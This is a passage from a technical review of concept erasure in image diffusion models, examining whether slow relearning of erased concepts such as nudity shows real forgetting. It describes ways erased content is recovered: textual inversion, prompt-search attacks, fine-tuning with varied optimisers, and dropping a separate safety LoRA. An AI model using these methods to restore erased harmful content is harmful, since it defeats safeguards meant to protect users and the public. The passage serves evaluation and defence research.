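Both kinds of evidence indicate that most concepts remain recoverable after ESD, but they often differ on which erasure method left more of a concept in the model.

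Relearning tests can conflict with other tests of whether a concept can be recovered. Textual inversion recovered the concept twice as often from ESD-x as from ESD-u, which suggests that ESD-x left more of it intact. Yet *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that ESD-x was four times as robust to relearning. UCE had the highest score of any method under textual inversion, but its erased celebrities and objects hardly returned when Suriyakumar and colleagues retrained the model on other things. RECE's model was the slowest of six to relearn nudity, but TINA+ recovered nudity from a RECE model in 93.2% of attempts.

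Such a conflict is easiest to explain for AdvUnlearn. Its model was much slower than five others to relearn Van Gogh, but TINA+ recovered his style from an AdvUnlearn model in 68% of attempts, about the average. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, and TINA+ uses an empty prompt, so TINA+ should work nearly as well on this model as on the original. Xiang and colleagues don't list the original's recovery rate, but 68% is a rough substitute. The rates for MACE, RECE and SPM were no lower, at 72% to 74%. STEREO's was 46%, which hints that some of the knowledge was really lost.

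These comparisons are between studies that used different concepts, detectors and settings. No published study appears to have run Lu and colleagues' probes, an inversion test and a timed relearning test on the same erased models. Such a study could also measure how far each erasure moved the weights, since closeness to the original weights is another possible sign of retained knowledge. However, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that even small differences in weights can reveal which concept was erased.

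As with a timed relearning test, we would need to run each probe on both the original model and one never trained on the concept. If the two scored the same, we could learn nothing about the erased models from that probe, however often it brought the concept back.

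## Does slow relearning prove that the knowledge is gone?

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model has lost a concept, because developers can train a model to relearn slowly without removing what it knows. General damage to the model, a badly chosen learning rate or retraining the wrong layers can also slow relearning. Slow relearning counts as evidence of forgetting only if checks rule out each of these causes.

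### Training a model to resist relearning

In meta-unlearning, the defence from Gao and colleagues, the developer simulates the fine-tuning that someone might later use to restore the concept, then changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. One round goes like this:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy for one or a few steps on pictures of the erased concept.
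2. Measure the copy's loss on the erased concept and on concepts that the model should keep.
3. Calculate how a small change to $\theta$, made before the fine-tuning, would have altered those losses.
4. Change $\theta$ in the direction that makes both losses higher after fine-tuning, and discard the copy.

For ESD and SDD, the developer also applies the ordinary erasure loss in every round. UCE and RECE calculate their edits directly, so the developer erases the concept first and then runs these rounds.

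In symbols, let $L_E(\theta)$ be the diffusion loss on pictures of the erased concept, $L_R(\theta)$ the loss on pictures of kept concepts, and $g_E$ and $g_R$ their gradients. One fine-tuning step of size $\tau$ moves the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \tau g_E$. Gao and colleagues minimise

$$-L_E(\theta') - \zeta\,[L_R(\theta') - L_R(\theta)],$$

where $\zeta$ sets how strongly relearning should harm the kept concepts. For a small step this is approximately

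$$-L_E(\theta) + \tau\lVert g_E\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\, g_E \cdot g_R.$$

The first term just adds more erasure, by raising the loss on the concept before any fine-tuning. The other two slow relearning. The second shrinks the gradient $g_E$. A fine-tuning step lowers $L_E$ by about $\tau\lVert g_E\rVert^2$, so a model with a smaller gradient learns less from each step. The last term pushes the gradient product described earlier below zero, so that every step towards nudity damages related concepts such as "woman". Gao and colleagues tracked this product in one layer of a UCE model over 100 rounds, and it fluctuated a lot but tended downwards, as intended.

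Both gradient terms describe only how the loss slopes at the starting weights, not how much knowledge of the concept remains in the model. A model could retain nearly all its knowledge of nudity even if the slope at those weights is small.

### How long the delay lasts

Gao and colleagues retrained the defended models on HRM-m, the same set of nude pictures they had used to retrain the ordinary erased models. The table gives the defended models' nudity scores in percent. The last column gives the number of updates, estimated by linear interpolation, that each defended model needed to match its undefended version's score after 50 updates.

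| Erased model | Before retraining | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 300 updates | Updates to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 0.00 | 8.45 | 13.38 | 23.94 | 26.06 | about 150 |
| ESD-u-3 | 0.00 | 3.52 | 19.01 | 26.76 | 26.76 | 200 |
| ESD-f-3 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 26.06 | 38.03 | 33.10 | about 150 |
| SDD | 0.00 | 20.42 | 45.07 | 42.25 | 48.59 | about 75 |
| UCE | 1.41 | 24.65 | 28.17 | 30.28 | 25.35 | more than 300 |
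| RECE | 4.23 | 7.04 | 10.56 | 15.49 | 13.38 | more than 300 |

The defence looks strongest early on. After 50 updates, the defended ESD-f-3 model had a nudity score of 2.11%, compared with 32.39% for the undefended one. After 200 updates, the scores were 38.03% and 60.56%. A test that stopped at update 50 would have suggested that the defended model had forgotten nudity almost completely, yet by update 200 it drew nudity in more than a third of its pictures. The defended SDD model reached half the original model's score at update 300, a level the undefended SDD model had passed before update 100.

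When Gao and colleagues retrained on HRM-s, the single-prompt set, the average score for the six defended models rose from 23.6% after 200 updates to 32.3% after 300, the last check, and it might have kept rising. The first-order formula gives a reason to expect this kind of delay. It describes the loss near the starting weights, and hundreds of updates can move the model to weights where the gradient is no longer small.

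The choice of optimiser could shorten the delay further. If every component of the gradient becomes ten times smaller, plain gradient descent takes steps a tenth as long. Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so they stay about the same length. Relearning with Adam could therefore cancel much of the benefit of the $\lVert g_E\rVert^2$ term, though not of the other gradient term, which depends on direction.

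Gao and colleagues report that the optimiser made little difference for ESD-u-3, with nudity scores of 26.76% for plain gradient descent, 25.35% for Adam and 26.06% for gradient descent with momentum. But they don't make clear whether they varied the optimiser in the simulated fine-tuning or the real one. In a neighbouring appendix table, the first entry for the defended ESD-u-3 model exactly matches the undefended model on picture quality, prompt matching and nudity after 50 updates, so the results of these extra tests may not all come from the defended model.

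### Slower to relearn but just as easy to prompt

One of Gao and colleagues' tests suggests that a defended model can relearn more slowly without having lost more knowledge. The prompt-search attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 64.79% of attempts on an ordinary RECE model and 62.68% on a defended one. They present this result as a sign that their defence preserves RECE's resistance to such prompts.

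For a test of forgetting, it matters more that nudity was almost equally easy to reach in both models. If that comparison used the same 142 prompts as the nudity scores, the difference is three prompts. Yet the defended model's nudity score stayed 7 to 9 points below the ordinary model's at every check during retraining. Someone who saw only the relearning curves would probably have concluded that the defended model contained less knowledge of nudity.

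### When slow relearning becomes the goal

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, by Khoa Tran and Simon Woo, makes slow relearning the explicit aim of an unlearning method. The exact form of their measure, the relearning convergence delay described earlier, is

$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^{\infty}\left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{full}})\right]dt.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the unlearned model after relearning for time $t$, $\theta_{\text{full}}$ is a model fully trained on the forgotten data, and $\Phi$ is the error on that data. In practice Tran and Woo add up the gaps over a limited number of steps.

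If the gap starts at $e_0$ and shrinks exponentially at rate $r$, the integral is $e_0/r$. A method can therefore increase the delay without removing any information, either by making the model worse at the start or by making it learn more slowly.

Tran and Woo's method tries to do both. In the notation above, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{rand}} - \eta\, g_R + c\,\eta\, g_E.$$

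The first two terms shrink the weights slightly (weight decay) and add a little random noise, $\theta_{\text{rand}}$. The term in $g_R$ trains the model on the data it should keep, with learning rate $\eta$. The last term, with strength $c$, raises the starting error by gradient ascent on the forgotten data. For Stable Diffusion, the decay factor $\alpha$ is 0.9999, so 1,000 updates would leave about 90% of the original weights' contribution ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$), before counting the gradients' effect.

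The noise is meant to make the loss harder to descend. Tran and Woo describe this difficulty with the condition number $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, the loss's largest curvature divided by its smallest. A high value means the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, where steps small enough to avoid overshooting across the valley make little progress along it. Networks with random weights tend to have high condition numbers, so mixing in random weights should raise the number again.

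Their main theorem states that

$$0 \le \text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left[L_E(\theta) - L_{\min}\right],$$

with both curvatures taken at the unlearned weights and $L_{\min}$ the lowest possible loss on the forgotten data. The proof assumes a convex loss (shaped like a single bowl), plain gradient descent with a particular step size, and a condition number that never rises during training. Neural networks do not generally have convex losses, and people usually fine-tune diffusion models with Adam.

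Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee slow relearning, because it gives an upper limit on the delay but no lower limit above zero. Raising the condition number raises the upper limit, but the true delay can stay far below it.

Two further results rely on similar assumptions. One bounds the error on the data that the model should keep, and this bound gets looser with more noise or more gradient ascent. The other shows that the error from stopping the sum after $K$ steps shrinks exponentially with $K$, at a rate that depends on the condition number. If the condition number is 1,000, the bound on this error falls only as fast as $e^{-K/1000}$, so the test has to run longer when the method works better.

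### The method made Stable Diffusion relearn faster

Tran and Woo added gradient ascent, noise or both to two existing methods for erasing nudity, ESD and SalUn. They measured the delay by using Adam to train each erased model to match the original model's noise predictions. Their FID values seem to be on a different scale from those in other papers, but lower is still better.

| Erasure | FID | Nudity score before relearning | Delay |
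|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.880 | 41.3% | 538.0 |
| ESD + gradient ascent | 0.515 | 41.5% | 526.7 |
| ESD + noise | 0.510 | 22.4% | 524.1 |
| ESD + both | 0.428 | 33.0% | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 1.938 | 50.0% | 530.4 |
| SalUn + gradient ascent | 0.627 | 33.7% | 523.8 |
| SalUn + noise | 0.742 | 27.2% | 525.4 |
| SalUn + both | 0.350 | 25.0% | 506.5 |

All six modified versions relearned faster than the method they were supposed to improve. In their abstract, Tran and Woo claim resistance to relearning in both classification and image generation, but when they discuss these results, they acknowledge that the modified models are more susceptible to relearning harmful content. They suggest that Adam is the reason, since they designed their method for gradient descent.

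Slow relearning may also be a result of damage to the model. Across the eight models, those with worse FID tended to have longer delays, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The modifications improved picture quality, so they may have sped up relearning by leaving the model in better condition. Eight related models are not enough to establish this, and the delays differ by only about 6% from shortest to longest. Still, the delay can be a misleading measure of forgetting, because plain SalUn had the second-longest delay even though it still drew nudity in half its test pictures before relearning.

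The classifier experiments are easier to interpret because they include a control, a network retrained without the forgotten data. In one comparison, the control had a delay of 44.91, compared with 30.82 for a network trained to give the forgotten pictures random labels, 8.37 for one unlearned with SCRUB, and 4.32 for one that only continued training on the other data. Here a longer delay seems to track forgetting, but the right target is the control's delay rather than the longest possible delay. On another set of photographs, SalUn had long delays, but its accuracy on the pictures it was meant to keep was only 56.9%, against 93.0% for the control.

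A measure can lose its value as evidence once developers train for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models that have lost a concept relearn it slowly, compared with 10% of models that have kept it. Slow relearning then multiplies the odds that a model has lost the concept by nine. If developers start training for slow relearning, and 80% of the models that kept the concept now relearn it slowly, the factor drops to about 1.1. Careful timing would not fix this, because most models of both kinds would relearn slowly.

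### Checking for damage with a new concept

IMMA, a forerunner of meta-unlearning that Zheng and Yeh proposed in 2023, shows that resistance to relearning can occur alongside damage to other concepts. It also simulates fine-tuning on the erased concept and changes the starting weights to make the result worse, but its objective has no term to protect other concepts. In Zheng and Yeh's tests on ten erased objects, LoRA fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but only to 2.2% with it. IMMA also cut average accuracy on the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. In the model with garbage trucks erased, accuracy on the other nine fell from 63.8% to 25.5%.

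Damage is unlikely to explain all of IMMA's effect, since accuracy on the other objects fell by less than a third while relearning almost stopped. To know how much it explains, we need to measure how well the defended model learns something new. Zheng and Yeh report that IMMA doesn't hurt this ability. But their score measures whether IMMA impairs the learning of other new concepts less than that of the target, so it can be positive even if IMMA impairs them all.

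Abdalla and colleagues tested the ability more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. They immunised models against one object, such as a tortoise plushie, and then used DreamBooth to teach them an unrelated one, such as a bass guitar. Models defended with IMMA generally learned the new object much less well than undefended models. With GIFT, the team's own defence, the results were close to those of an undefended model. GIFT raises the loss on the immunised concept and trains the network's internal activity for that concept to resemble random noise, while also training on safe pictures.

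A later defence, ResAlign, does well on this check. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) used DreamBooth to teach a particular dog to the original model and to a ResAlign model with sexual content erased. On a scale from 0 to 1 for resemblance to the real dog, the original model scored 0.876 and the ResAlign model 0.861, so there was little sign of general damage. However, these scores were taken at the end of training, and a model that learned the dog half as fast could still get a similar score, so the check should count the updates each model needs to learn the dog.

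A model may still know an erased concept even if it relearns that concept slowly and learns a new dog at normal speed. Defences such as meta-unlearning are designed to slow the relearning of one concept without affecting anything else. Gao and colleagues' defended models still generated normal pictures after 100 updates on harmless images. Testing a model on a new dog can therefore rule out general damage, but it can't show whether the model has forgotten the erased concept or only resists relearning it.

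### Trying other settings and fine-tuning methods

A defence may work only against the kind of fine-tuning that its developers simulated. ResAlign simulates many kinds, with three learning rates, between 5 and 30 steps, two optimisers, and either LoRA or full training. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this variety by fine-tuning models on harmless pictures and then counting the sexual images they generated. Without any simulation, 22.7% of the test images were sexual. Simulating one fixed set-up reduced this only to 18.3%. Varying the simulated data reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well reduced it to 1.9%.

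The optimiser affected the result even for ResAlign. After LoRA training on one set of harmless pictures, 1.2% of test images were sexual with plain gradient descent, 4.8% with AdamW and 6.9% with Adam. Across learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, training on the same pictures left the share of sexual images between about 4% and 7%. Gao and colleagues used a single learning rate, $10^{-5}$, for all their retraining on the erased concepts, so their curves can't show whether a higher rate would have overcome the defence sooner.

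IMMA's effect varied with the fine-tuning method. Zheng and Yeh measured how much IMMA reduced the resemblance between a model's pictures and a new object the model was meant to learn. The average reduction was 37% for textual inversion and 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA, but only 12% for full DreamBooth. Models trained with full DreamBooth learned a chair and a lighthouse slightly better with IMMA than without it. A researcher who tested only textual inversion would have thought the defence about three times as strong as it was against full DreamBooth.

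A fair test therefore looks for the settings that suit each model best. If $K(\theta, s)$ is the number of relearning steps for a model with weights $\theta$ under settings $s$, the figure to report is

$$K_{\text{best}}(\theta) = \min_{s} K(\theta, s),$$

taken over the same list of optimisers, learning rates and fine-tuning methods for the erased model and the never-trained control. The smallest of many noisy results will tend to be too low by luck, so the experimenter should choose the settings with one set of random seeds and measure the step count with another.

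AdvUnlearn's model may have been slow to relearn Van Gogh only because the LoRA did not modify its edited text encoder. Relearning tests should therefore include retraining every part of the model.

In an extreme case, the erased concept can be recovered without any retraining. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) proposes keeping the safety training in a separate LoRA, which the owner removes before fine-tuning on harmless data and puts back afterwards. This protects the erasure from accidental damage. But if the LoRA contains the whole erasure, anyone with the weights can leave it off and get the original model back, even if the model with the LoRA attached relearns the concept slowly.

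### Resistance beyond what forgetting would cause

The tests also need to run long enough. An ESD model recovered Van Gogh's style by update 100, but a GIFT model showed no sign of it until about update 600. After that, the GIFT model's pictures looked like the paintings in its training set but did not follow the prompt. When Abdalla and colleagues asked for a cat in Van Gogh's style, the model produced something close to a training picture, with no proper cat.

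They interpret this as success, because the model didn't regain the ability to use the style on new subjects. But that would be odd for a model that had merely forgotten Van Gogh. The *Opt-In Art* model, which had never trained on paintings, could apply a painter's style to new subjects after 1,000 updates. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that GIFT did more than remove the model's knowledge of the style, either by damaging something the model needs to learn it or by making the weights harder to tune towards it.

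If the resistance depends on the exact starting weights, harmless training might remove it by moving the weights elsewhere. To test this, someone could fine-tune a defended model on ordinary photographs and then retrain it on the erased concept. If the model now relearned the concept quickly, that would be good evidence that the knowledge had been there all along. To improve a GIFT model's pictures, Abdalla and colleagues trained it for 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains, and found that it became *more* resistant to relearning explicit content. They leave the cause to future work. One result with one prompt doesn't rule out that harmless training could remove the resistance, but it shows that this kind of resistance can survive that much unrelated training.

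ResAlign's analysis helps to explain why resistance to harmless training is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate relearning. Li and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a small random push on the weights and show that their method favours flat regions, where such a push has little effect. But someone who retrains on the erased concept pushes the weights in a chosen direction. When Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the training data, every model became less safe. With 20% or more explicit pictures, most of the other erased models approached the original model's rate of generating sexual images, while the ResAlign model stayed well below it.

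Li and colleagues doubt that any defence can fully prevent deliberate relearning, because a user can treat the erased concept as new and teach it from scratch. If a defended model takes three times as long to learn the concept as a control that was never trained on it, with the best settings for each, the extra time must come from resistance or damage, and the model could still have the knowledge.
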